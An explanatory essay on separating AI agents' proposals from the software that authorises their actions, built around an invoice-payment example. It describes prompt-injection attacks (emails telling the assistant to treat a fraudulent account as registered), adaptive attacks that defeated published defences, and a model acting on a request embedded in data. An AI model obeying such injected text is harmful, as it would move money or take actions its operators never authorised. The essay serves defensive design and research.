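# Runtime authority separation: letting AI components perceive and propose without authorising actions

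## What does it mean to let an AI perceive and propose but not authorise?

Runtime authority separation is a way of building software around an AI model so that the model can read incoming material and propose actions, while separate software that the model cannot alter determines which of those actions take place. It matters for AI agents, in which a language model calls tools (programs that send mail, change records or move money). Unlike written text, a tool call takes effect without a reader having to act on it, so someone has to decide beforehand which calls to allow.

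Suppose a company has an AI assistant that reads supplier email. One message contains an invoice for €4,200 and gives new bank details. The company's rules allow automatic payment of up to €5,000 to a registered account for delivered goods, but a person must approve any new account.

In a direct build, the assistant holds the credentials for the bank's payment interface, and the company's rules are in the model's instructions. The model reads the invoice and writes a payment call, which a short program forwards to the bank. If the model misses the changed account, or acts on a claim in the email that finance has already cleared it, the payment goes through. In a separated build, the model has no bank credentials. It fills in a form with the payee, account, amount and invoice number. Another program looks for the account in the supplier register, doesn't find it, and sends the case to a person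 in finance. Even if the model has made the same mistake, the payment waits for that person's review.

In a refund example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the model's text "process the refund" is information, a planner's adoption of that text is a decision, and a tool call with credentials that can move money is an action. The direct build combines all three in one event, which the paper regards as no governance at all. That is slightly too strong, since instructions do stop some bad payments. In a *PROVISO* (2026) example very close to the invoice case, a user asks for payment to one account, the model proposes a transfer to another, and a controller outside the model chooses which action to commit.

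### The terms

In both builds, the model perceives by turning raw input, here an email and its attachment, into claims about the world, such as "the amount is €4,200". A proposal is a structured request for an action, which has no effect until something else authorises it. In an engineering pattern that O'Reilly published, the agent can change things only by emitting a typed proposal. In that pattern's insurance example, the checking software validates the insured value, the premium and the industry. The model's written justification and stated confidence go into the audit record and can at most send the case to a person.

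A permission is a single rule that allows a named operation under stated conditions, like the company's rule for payments up to €5,000. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority for a task, such as settling supplier invoices within the company's rules. An approval is an explicit confirmation by a user or designated reviewer that allows a sensitive operation or widens the grant. These definitions follow Zhou and Zhang's (2026) survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, which also distinguishes the availability of a tool from authorisation to use it. If a payment tool is on the assistant's list, the assistant can call it but may not be authorised to send €4,200 to this account.

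The meaning of "authority" is less settled. Zhou and Zhang define it by the resources that a user, agent or service *may* access and the effects it *may* produce. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a security company's preprint, use the word for power, legitimate or not, that changes which outcomes are reachable. This causal sense is more useful for checking a design. It defines a component's authority as the set of effects the component can bring about, directly or through others. In the direct build, the model's authority therefore covers every payment that its credentials allow, even payments that the company's rules forbid.

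An execution state machine is software that records which stage an action has reached and allows only listed moves from one stage to the next. A guard is a condition that must hold before the machine makes a given move. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes a machine in which an action reaches the state ACTION_ADMITTED only if the plan covers it, its checks pass and the authority is in place. A case with missing facts goes into HELD and may continue once they arrive. A case with a confirmed violation goes into REJECTED, and unrelated evidence cannot turn that into a pass. The invoice belongs in a held state because nothing yet shows fraud and nobody has approved the account.

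The commit point is the moment after which a tool can no longer withdraw the outside effect of its action. For the invoice, that is roughly when the bank accepts the transfer. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, puts the decisive check at the last point where the system can withhold the effect, because an approval can lapse while the agent is still preparing its request. The paper collects seventeen security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In twelve, the approval did not cover the action the product executed, and in five, it remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed.

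The ideas behind this separation are decades old. In their preprint, Wu, Wang and Zhang trace capabilities (unforgeable references that name an object and carry the right to use it) to Dennis and Van Horn in 1966, and the reference monitor (a mechanism that checks every access against a policy) to Anderson in 1972. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper is the usual source for least privilege (give each component only the rights its task needs) and complete mediation (no protected effect occurs without passing the check). Safety engineering has a parallel tradition called runtime assurance. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as placing an assured decision component between an insufficiently assured controller and the system it drives.

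### A condition that can be tested

The claim that a model "only proposes" is easy to draw in a diagram and hard to check in that form. A checkable version needs some notation. Let $s$ be the authorising state: the supplier register, the delivery records, the approvals given and any budget left. Let $P$ be the policy, $a$ a proposal, and $\sigma$ the function that decides. The permitted moves are

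$$A(s,P) = \{\,a : \sigma(a,s,P) = \text{allow}\,\}.$$

The separation holds when both of these are true:

1. The model has no write access to $s$ or $P$. The only way its output can change either is through a proposal that the deciding software processes under its own rules.
2. For a given $s$ and $P$, the set $A(s,P)$ is the same whatever the model outputs.

The model's output either selects an action from the permitted set or is refused. A tester can freeze the state and the policy, submit the same proposal many times with different surrounding text (polite, urgent, claiming the director's approval), and see whether the decision changes. To test write access, the tester lists everything the model can write to and checks whether any guard reads from it.

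*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) states a theorem that if the function that authorises actions is deterministic, contains no language model and checks every action before it is executed, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that the function denies. The theorem follows almost directly from its premises, so nearly all the work is in building a real system that satisfies them.

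A guard can satisfy the condition on paper without restricting the model. The company pays only for delivered goods, so the guard needs a source for the delivery status. If the model can write "delivered" into the delivery records, it has write access to the state and there is no separation. If the model instead fills in "delivered" as a field on the proposal, both parts of the condition hold on paper, but the permitted set includes every payment that the model labels as delivered. The remedy in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) is to treat the proposal as data and derive the security-relevant facts again from authoritative sources, in this case the warehouse's own record.

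A proposal can also include a change to the authorising state, for example "register this account, then pay into it". *Beyond Memory* (2026) evaluates authorisation for such bundles against the state *before* the change, so that a proposal cannot authorise itself. In this example, the supplier register does not yet contain the account, so the bundle goes to a person.

### Accepted requests change what comes next

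The condition fixes the permitted set for one state, but the state moves. Write $\delta$ for the update that follows an accepted proposal:

$$s' = \delta(s,a) \quad \text{if } a \in A(s,P).$$

Suppose the company adds a daily ceiling of €10,000 on automatic payments. Once the model's choices have led to two accepted payments of €4,200, only €1,600 remains, and a third payment of the same size fails a guard that it would have passed that morning. Even refused requests can have a consequence listed in the rules. In O'Reilly's pattern, an agent that uses up its allowance of escalations to a person (three an hour, say) is suspended. The rules already provided for each of these changes, so by induction the model can affect which state the system reaches, but only among the states that the policy makes reachable from the starting state, given the same outside events.

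This is weaker than noninterference, a standard property in information security. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) describes a violation of noninterference as two runs that have the same low inputs but different low outputs, where "low" marks what the protected inputs must not affect. If the model's output were the protected input, the bank records would have to be identical whatever the model proposed, and the assistant would be useless. *APPA* (2026) presents a theorem that model output cannot forge a ruling or expand a mandate, but explicitly disclaims general noninterference.

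*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language and monitor under which an agent may call the execution interface but may not change the policy, register values or issue approvals. The monitor charges each call to a quota before the tool runs and keeps the charge if the call fails. *AID-Guard* (2026) also keeps the charge when it is unclear whether the provider carried out the request, and it blocks automatic replacement because a retry might pay twice.

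When permissions overlap, loosening one can block a legitimate sequence of actions and allow a forbidden one, even though every check works correctly. In one of the Agenra examples, an agent may delete object B once and object A once, and the monitor checks the permission for B first. An administrator then widens that permission to cover either object. Deleting A now uses up that permission, so the agent can no longer delete B afterwards, but it can delete A a second time.

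### Four things people confuse with it

Authentication establishes who is acting, so the bank can verify the assistant's key without learning whether this payment is in order. *Faramesh*, a company preprint (Fatmi, 2026), makes the same point about identity management, which governs who may act but does not settle whether a specific action should execute. Zhou and Zhang show how a restriction gets lost. A user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, the system turns this into a credential for sending mail, and the mail service then has no grounds to refuse a message to Bob.

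Sandboxing limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. A sandbox can stop all payments by blocking the bank's address, but if it only opens the address, bad payments get through along with good ones. The separation still relies on confinement to block other ways of producing the same effect. Agenra uses object references inside one Python process to keep the agent away from its policy, but Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that this does not isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent that can run such code next to the monitor would also need a sandbox.

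An instruction in the prompt is an input to the model, and the model's output may not comply with it. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), role prompts can usefully steer behaviour but don't establish an enforceable boundary by themselves. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, compared three designs on 36 scripted attacks. An agent with direct access to execution accepted all 36. A "prompt policy" version, which ran common checks in the layer that orchestrates the model, accepted 20. It caught excessive amounts and missing approvals but let through injected overrides, replays and recipients swapped after the check. The separated version accepted none, and all three designs accepted the eight legitimate requests. The tests used no live model, and Gong and colleagues say that rates of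 exactly zero or one are expected when a mechanism is mandatory or absent. The results therefore show which attacks each design lets through but don't measure how often such attacks would succeed in practice.

A well-behaved model makes better proposals, which saves work even if the software would refuse the bad ones, but good behaviour does not reduce the model's authority. A well-behaved model can also act on an approval that somebody has since withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro ran five models on service tasks whose prompts stated the authorisation rule. Without a signal that the authorisation had changed, all five usually finished the task with an unauthorised effect, even where a read tool would have revealed the change. In a separate set of coding tasks, a publishing service that checked only the resource applied all twelve production writes whose approval had been revoked, while one that also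 checked the approval applied none.

### What a permitted action can still get wrong

The separation limits which actions can happen, but it doesn't ensure that a permitted action is wise. If a registered supplier sends an inflated bill of €4,200 for goods that did arrive, the company still pays it automatically under its rules. Bhattarai and Vu therefore distinguish authorisation security from overall safety, because a user who is allowed to send email can still send harmful email. Permitted actions can also add up to something the policy was meant to prevent, which is the subject of *Local Allow, Global Deny*. For example, a €9,000 bill split into two payments of €4,500 gets around the €5,000 limit unless a guard checks the total.

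The separation also does not ensure that a reported fact is true. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues describe a compromised directory that returns the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its rule to trust the directory. The supplier register has the same weakness. If a fraudster gets a false account into it, the payment program will treat that account as registered.

Human approval has a milder form of this problem. The model cannot write the approval, but it may well write the summary that the person in finance reads before giving one. Agenra's monitor checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but does not check the reviewer's judgement.

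## Why can the model not keep the boundary by itself?

The company could write its rules into the model's instructions and train the model to follow them whatever an email contains. This would be simpler than a separated build, which needs extra software and sends more cases to people. The main obstacle is prompt injection, in which a model follows text placed in the content it reads as if that text were an instruction. For example, the supplier's email could contain a line telling the assistant to treat the new account as registered. Security researchers call this indirect injection because the text arrives in material the agent reads while working, whereas in direct injection it arrives in the user's own message. Indirect injection is the bigger worry for the invoice assistant, since anyone who knows the company's email address can try it.

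The same failure can happen without an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) shows a simulated email client instructed to summarise messages and never act on requests in them. In a harmless message about a team event, a colleague asked for a prompt confirmation, and the model issued the call to send one.

### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments it processes). The developer's rules, the user's request and the supplier's email are all stretches of that sequence. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, write the input as

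$$z = \mathrm{concat}(I_T, O_U),$$

where $I_T$ is the trusted instructions and $O_U$ the untrusted material. When the model computes its next token, any part of $z$ can affect the result. A developer can put markers around the email, but the markers are just more tokens, and nothing in the calculation forces the influence of the marked text to zero.

Natural language also has no grammar that separates instructions from data. The same sentence, "Please use the new account", is an instruction if the finance director writes it to the assistant, but only data if the supplier writes it in an email. Developers also train models to follow instructions, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) points out that the model learns to follow them wherever they appear.

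A rule in the prompt is one of several influences on the output. Training can give it a lot of weight, but other text can still outweigh it, so the prompt cannot guarantee that the model will follow the rule. This argument does not establish how often the model will break it. The argument also depends on how developers build models today. Zverev and colleagues suspect that a real solution needs a new architecture, and the argument would not apply to a model that kept track of who wrote each token in some way that text could not override.

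### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases had a very similar problem. A website would build a query in SQL, the standard database language, by pasting a visitor's input into a command. If the input contained fragments of SQL, the database parsed them as part of the command, a flaw known as SQL injection. Parameterised queries fixed this. The program sends the query with an empty slot, and the database settles the query's structure before the visitor's input goes into the slot, so it treats any input as a value. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that fixing the structure in advance, rather than recognising malicious queries better, solved SQL injection. They find the same pattern in buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, where attackers' data also entered a channel that carried control information.

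The fix works because a parser can determine the structure of a query before it sees the input. A language model has no such earlier step. Reading the invoice means letting its words affect the output, and if the email could not influence the model, the model could not report the amount.

In the separated build, however, ordinary software outside the model parses the payment form, which has fixed fields. Text in the email can change what the model puts in the account field, but it cannot add a field that approves the account.

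*Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) reaches a related conclusion from a problem with no attacker. Operators keep editing an agent's persona (its instructions, tone and self-presentation), while auditors need its actions to remain traceable. Changes to the agent's tone and changes to what it does are both made by editing prompt text, and no signal at compile time or runtime reliably tells them apart, a problem Xi calls representational indistinguishability.

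Xi accepts that one system can treat the two differently, since a rule engine can apply different rules to different types of object. But Xi argues that any such system must add a typed record of each change, a gate outside the model's context and an audit record that stays stable when the persona changes, which together rebuild the separation inside the system. In the invoice example, the company can keep everything in one application, but something other than prompt text has to record that the bank details came from the supplier, and something other than the model has to act on that record. Xi describes this as an architectural argument rather than a formal proof, which seems right because the step from "the gate is in the prompt" to "text can override the gate" rests on the evidence about prompt injection.

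### How well do models separate instructions from data?

Zverev and colleagues tried to measure the problem directly. Take a task $s$, some data $d$ and a short extra request $x$, which they call a probe. For a model $g$, the separation score is

$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ measures how different two distributions of outputs are. The score compares the model's behaviour when the probe is in the data with its behaviour when the probe is in the instructions. A model that treats both cases alike scores zero.

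In practice, the probes had one-word answers. For instance, the model is asked to classify the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and the data ends with a request for the word for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe instead of treating it as part of the data. The practical score covers only the probes that a model answers when they are in its instructions. It is the share of these that the model leaves unanswered when they are in the data.

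Across 9,160 such items, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% with no special measures. Larger models did no better. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%. The seven open models averaged 37.5%, which rose to 52.6% with the best of several prompt templates and to 95.5% with fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also made the models worse at following legitimate instructions. When the probe was an instruction, the share they answered fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

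The exception is GPT-4, whose score rose to 95.3% with a good prompt and no loss of usefulness, although it still carried out hundreds of probes it should not have. Zverev and colleagues treat this result with caution because GPT-4 had helped to generate the test items.

I don't put much weight on the exact percentages today. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test put the "data" in the ordinary user message, which developers train models to respond to. The study supports the narrower claim that none of the models had a dedicated mechanism for the distinction, and that none of the standard remedies reliably supplied one without a drawback.

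### Describing a boundary and enforcing one

Alpay and Alpay distinguish annotation from enforcement. An annotation is text that describes a boundary, such as a warning that everything between two markers is data. Enforcement removes the forbidden item before it reaches the model, or rejects the forbidden action afterwards. If a defence only annotates, the forbidden item still reaches the model, and any safety argument depends on how likely the model is to use it.

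Their experiment ran two very small models through 48 attacks for each defence. The attacks worked 18 times with no defence and 21 times with markers around the untrusted text. A difference of three runs is too small to show that markers do harm. Markers reduced forbidden tool requests from 15 of 16 to 11 of 16, but leaks of another customer's record rose from 3 of 16 to 9 of 16. When software removed that record before the model ran, there were no leaks.

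The paper's bound on executed violations can be simplified to

$$R \le r\,p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model proposes a forbidden action and $r$ bounds the probability that an independent check misses it. Better training and better prompts lower $p$. For a rule that software can decide exactly, such as "the account must be in the register", correct code with an accurate register makes $r$ zero, and then $p$ no longer matters for that rule.

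This is why security practitioners say that a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) is not a control. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who write that "the model is never the control". Their example is an agent instructed to show each user only the records that user may see. They would instead limit the database query to the user's permissions, so that the model never receives the other records.

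### Defences that held until the attacker adapted

Developers have nevertheless published many defences with attack success rates close to zero, usually measured against a fixed collection of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve of these defences with attacks adapted to each one. They used automated methods that generate candidate texts, score the results and revise, and also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

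| Kind of defence | Attack success after adaptation |
|---|---|
| Wording added to the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%; RPO 98% |
| Training against known attacks | StruQ in every case tested; MetaSecAlign 96%; Circuit Breakers 100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor above 90%; PIGuard 71% |
| Tests hidden from the attacker | MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows its design; Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

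StruQ, the closest imitation of a parameterised query, trains a model to follow instructions only inside a specially marked block. Keeping to that block is learned behaviour, however, and the attacks got past it. MetaSecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark, but the rate in these tests was 96%.

The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so these rates cannot be used to rank them. RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the detectors run beside the model rather than inside it. The automated attackers had plenty of computing power and could see the detectors' confidence scores, which a fraudster emailing a company could not. But on a selected subset of scenarios, people with limited feedback collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test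 can never prove a defence robust, even if every attack in it fails.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a more recent case that followed the same course, a commissioned test of an automatic safety check in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. The researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

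According to Heaton, Rehberger's attack did not tell the model to do anything harmful, so even perfect separation of instructions from data might not have stopped it. The invoice assistant is exposed in the same way, because "finance approved this account on Tuesday" is a claim rather than an instruction. A model that ignores every instruction in the email could still accept the claim and propose the payment.

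### Repeated attempts

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted prompt injection better than its rivals when Anthropic released it in late 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred.

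If the attempts were independent, a 4.7% chance of success on each would give an attacker about a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The measured rates are lower, presumably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others, but they still rise enough that the single-attempt rate substantially understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

The success rate also depends on the setting. For the next model, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

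More recent models do much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July 2026 figures for attack success within fifteen attempts: 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from a newer benchmark, so they are not directly comparable with the Opus 4.5 results. TechFeed describes the benchmark as 28 scenarios with 1,130 widely applicable attacks, so it shows little about how well the models resist an attacker who tailors the text to one company's assistant.

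*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol's robustness at 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect. If that score is the share of attacks that fail, about one indirect attack in 35 still succeeded. Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the success rate within fifteen attacks was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a rate of 64.7% for another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

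### What better training is worth

Those differences are a good reason to care which model the assistant uses, and so is the trend for browser agents. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's models without safeguards succeeded 50.7% of the time for Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% for Opus 4.8, and that safeguards cut the Opus 4.8 rate to 0.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 scenarios.

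That is a strong result, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how often future attacks will succeed. Attackers don't choose attacks at random, but even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of future attacks, zero successes would only rule out success rates above roughly 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

Developers are also getting better at finding weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play because the company's latest models had saturated the common tests. But a larger set of attacks is not always better training material. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on the output of two attack tools. The version trained on 7,132 successful attacks later fell to new ones in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with at most 11 for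 the version trained on 4,282. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the larger collection mostly repeating a few tricks in different words.

Their own method, PIPETTE, rewards variety in the attacks and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. The hardened model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% against 61.86%), so the loss of usefulness that Zverev and colleagues saw is not inevitable. Attackers who rewrote their text over around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

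The evidence here supports the view of Narisetty and colleagues that defences inside the model can work well and still provide no guarantee. Schneier on Security goes slightly further than this evidence by saying that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case", while acknowledging that specific defences are improving. Nobody has shown that training must always fail, or derived a limit on how often a trained model will fail against an attacker who adapts.

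How much training helps the company depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose the company receives 1,000 malicious invoices in a year, one attempt each, and the benchmark rates carry over. At the 3.1% single-attempt rate that Schneier on Security quotes for GPT-5.6 Sol, 31 of them would mislead the model. At the 0.2% that TechFeed gives for Opus 5, two would. Those two failures would result in two payments to a fraudster in the direct build, but in the separated build they would only produce two proposals to pay an unregistered account, both of which would go to finance for review.

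## How does a state machine hold the authority to act?

If a misled model can only propose actions, the outcome depends on the software that receives its proposals. James Anderson's 1972 report on the reference monitor is the usual specification for such software. As Gong and colleagues summarise it, every security-relevant access must pass through the monitor, nothing may tamper with it, and it must be small or well structured enough for people to evaluate.

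For the invoice assistant, "always invoked" means every route to the bank goes through the check, including an old script that finance still runs at month end. "Tamperproof" means neither the model nor any code it can run can change the checking program, the company's rules or the approval records. "Small enough to verify" means a reviewer can work through the code and its tests and conclude that the check always stops payments to unregistered accounts.

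A payment may wait hours for a person in finance, and the facts may change meanwhile, so a monitor that only returns yes or no is not enough. The state machine records that the payment is waiting and lists the events that can move it to another state. The company ties the release of the bank credentials to one of those transitions, so the payment program can use them only after the machine has reached a permitted state.

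### The path of one action

The preprint on Faramesh, which Fatmi released in January 2026, describes this path stage by stage:

1. The agent submits a proposal, and the machine enters the state Proposed.
2. Software rewrites the proposal in a canonical form, a single standard way of writing each action. It also computes a hash of that form, a short fingerprint that changes if any field changes.
3. In the state Evaluating, the monitor computes a decision from the canonical action $A$, the policy $P$ and the system state $S$:

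$$d = B(A,P,S), \qquad d \in \{\text{PERMIT},\ \text{DEFER},\ \text{DENY}\}.$$

4. The monitor records the decision with the action's hash, the policy version and a hash of the state. Each record also contains the hash of the one before it, so a later deletion or reordering shows up.
5. PERMIT leads to the state Permitted and produces a signed permit that carries the action's hash. DENY leads to Denied and ends the attempt. DEFER leads to Deferred, where the action waits for something like a human approval and then returns to Evaluating.
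6. The executor, the program with access to the tool, runs the action only if it receives a valid permit with a matching hash.

$B$ has the same role as the deciding function $\sigma$ in the first section, except that it takes a canonical action as input. Here $A$ stands for that one action, not the permitted set. Faramesh's log records decisions but not executions, so the company would need a second record from the executor to know whether the money left.

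The canonical form has fields for the actor, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, the scope of impact and the context. It leaves out the agent's justification, so an urgent tone in the email cannot reach the guard. For the invoice, the software would turn "EUR 4.200,00" and "€4,200" into the same number of cents and strip the spaces from the account number. Without this step, an extra space could get a blocked account past a rule, or make a duplicate payment look new.

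Converting an action to canonical form also creates a risk. In one of Fatmi's examples, the conversion removes a trailing space from the body of an email. That is harmless in an email, but removing a trailing space from a file name can make it refer to a different file. If the monitor checks the canonical form and the executor runs the original, the company has performed an action other than the one it approved. The executor should therefore run the canonical form.

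### Why the same inputs must give the same decision

Fatmi requires $B$ to be deterministic, so nothing outside $A$, $P$ and $S$ may affect the decision. Fatmi writes this as $B(A,P,S) = B(A,P,S)$, but that equation is true of any function. The time, the exchange rate and any approvals must be in $S$ before evaluation starts, and the monitor should not look things up over the network during evaluation.

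One reason to use a deterministic check is that agents retry. Suppose a check wrongly permits a bad payment 1% of the time, at random. An agent that submits the payment 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it through. A deterministic check may also be wrong about that payment, but resubmitting it doesn't change the result, and an engineer who finds the error can reproduce it.

Determinism also lets an auditor replay old decisions without repeating the actions. Fatmi re-evaluated past actions under a stricter policy, which denied some that had been permitted. Determinism makes the wording test from the first section conclusive too, because chance cannot explain a changed decision.

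Human judgement is an input to this scheme. When the person in finance approves the new account, the approval becomes part of $S$ and the monitor runs $B$ again. The approval doesn't release the payment directly, so if other payments have used up the daily ceiling in the meantime, the approved payment still fails.

Faramesh fails closed when the monitor cannot reach a decision. A crash, timeout or missing policy never counts as permission, and an action without a valid decision record enters the Denied state. Fatmi reports that all 200 tests with a timeout or an emergency stop ended in denial or deferral. For the invoice, a missing delivery record is a reason to defer, since the record may still arrive.

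Faramesh also has a "shadow mode", which evaluates and records actions without enforcing the decisions. This is a sensible way to test a policy, but a payment marked DENY still goes through. Shadow mode conflicts with Fatmi's own rule that an action runs only if the decision is PERMIT. An auditor who sees denials in the log should check which mode was on.

### Permits that work once

A valid permit could still pay the same invoice twice, so Faramesh adds a single-use rule:

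$$\text{Execute}(A) \iff d = \text{PERMIT} \ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{Consumed}(h),$$

where $h$ is the action's hash and $\text{Consumed}(h)$ becomes true once the action has run. A policy can exempt actions that are safe to repeat. In Fatmi's test, 64 concurrent workers sent a million copies of one request, and none of them caused a second execution.

The rule works only if the hash covers the right fields. If the form contains just the payee, account and amount, next month's legitimate bill for €4,200 has the same hash as this month's, and the machine blocks it. Adding the invoice number fixes that, but the model fills in the number, and changing "2291" to "2291-A" gives an old invoice a new hash. The guard therefore also has to look up the invoice number in the purchasing records.

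The payment design by Gong and colleagues uses a similar signed token, which also carries the approval reference and a nonce (a number valid for only one use). The payment adapter verifies the token itself instead of relying on the component that issued it. This is how their separated design stopped the replays and swapped recipients mentioned in the first section.

### What Faramesh's test figures show

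Fatmi measured a median decision time of 2.24 milliseconds, with 95% of decisions taking less than 9.61 milliseconds. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, measured with artificial requests on one Apple M1 workstation with a local log. A monitor that shares its state across several machines would probably be slower, but a delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters for a supplier payment.

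The coverage figure is harder to interpret. Fatmi defines it as

$$\text{Coverage} = 1 - \frac{\text{executions without a valid permit}}{\text{all execution attempts}}$$

and reports 0.9993 in normal operation and 0.9987 when the test also included deliberate bypass attempts. Taken literally, 7 and 13 of every 10,000 attempts were executions without a valid permit. But Fatmi also reports that every bypass attempt failed, including 10,000 direct calls to the tool and 10,000 calls through a different client library.

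These claims are inconsistent under the stated formula. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to injected faults, malformed requests and probes that never received a permit. Most likely, the count includes attempts the executor refused. In that case, 0.9993 mostly reflects how many bad requests the test sent and gives little information about protection. If those actions did run, the monitor was not always invoked, and the claim of no successful bypass is false.

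The zero is also weaker evidence than the 10,000 attempts suggest. A deterministic check gives the same answer to the same attempt every time, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many different routes the test tried. The tests also used an executor that already required a permit, whereas the danger in a real company is a tool that doesn't require one. Fatmi's guarantee assumes that no such tool exists and treats any unchecked route as a deployment error. That is a fair way to state a theorem, but the company still has to find unchecked routes such as the month-end script.

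Faramesh's local mode may not meet Anderson's tamperproof requirement, because the agent and the monitor typically share a process or a machine. Fatmi says that the guarantees are the same as in the distributed version, but this holds only if the agent cannot run code that reaches the monitor's memory or files. If an agent writes and runs its own programs, the company would need to put the monitor where those programs cannot reach it.

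### How much the model steers the machine

Many agent products contain a state machine, but whether it separates proposing from authorising depends on what the model can do to the machine.

| What the model does | In the invoice case | Does this meet the separation condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the next state | Reads the rules, then chooses "ask finance" or "pay" | No |
| Writes a label that a guard reads | Writes "account verified", and the machine moves to "pay" | Not if any label can open the way to a payment |
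| Submits a request | Fills in the form, and the guard consults the supplier register | Yes, if the model cannot write to anything the guard relies on |

WorldBuilder013 and Li (2026), in *HEXIS*, built a system in which the model writes labels. It takes an agent skill, a document that tells an agent how to do some type of task, and compiles it into a state machine. In each state, a model or a tool does one piece of work and stores the result in variables. A "judge" state asks the model for one label from a fixed list, such as pass or fail. The software then follows the first outgoing edge whose guard is true:

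$$j^* = \min\{\, j : g_j(\nu^+) = \text{true} \,\},$$

where $\nu^+$ is the set of variable values after the work and $g_j$ is the guard on edge $j$.

Their baseline gives the model the skill as text and lets it choose every operation. If the model has a 2% chance of departing from the procedure at each step, it will do so at least once in about a third of 20-step tasks. Across four benchmarks and four models, the compiled machines raised task success by an average of 16.2 percentage points over this baseline. On a mathematics benchmark, the machines met every checkable requirement in 91.7% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 23.1% to 79.3% for the baseline.

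When WorldBuilder013 and Li gave the models the same machine as prompt text instead of running it, success fell by 16.8 points and compliance by 28.0 on average. So most of the benefit came from software following the machine's edges rather than from a clearer description of the procedure. But the benchmarks cover tasks like editing spreadsheets and answering questions about long documents, and none of them includes an attacker. They show that a machine makes a cooperative model more reliable, but they don't test whether it can contain a misled one.

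We can assess the security of such a machine by assuming that an attacker chooses every label and checking which effects remain reachable. HEXIS already has a suitable check, although it is meant for compliance. To confirm that operation $o_1$ always comes before $o_2$, the compiler deletes the states that perform $o_1$ and tests whether any path still leads to $o_2$. If $o_1$ is "ask finance" and $o_2$ is "pay", then in a machine that passes, no sequence of labels leads to payment without first asking finance.

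That is still not enough, because the check shows only that the machine requested finance's approval, not that finance gave it. A machine that pays after finance refuses would still pass the check. The guard on the edge to "pay" must also read finance's answer from a record that the model cannot write to.

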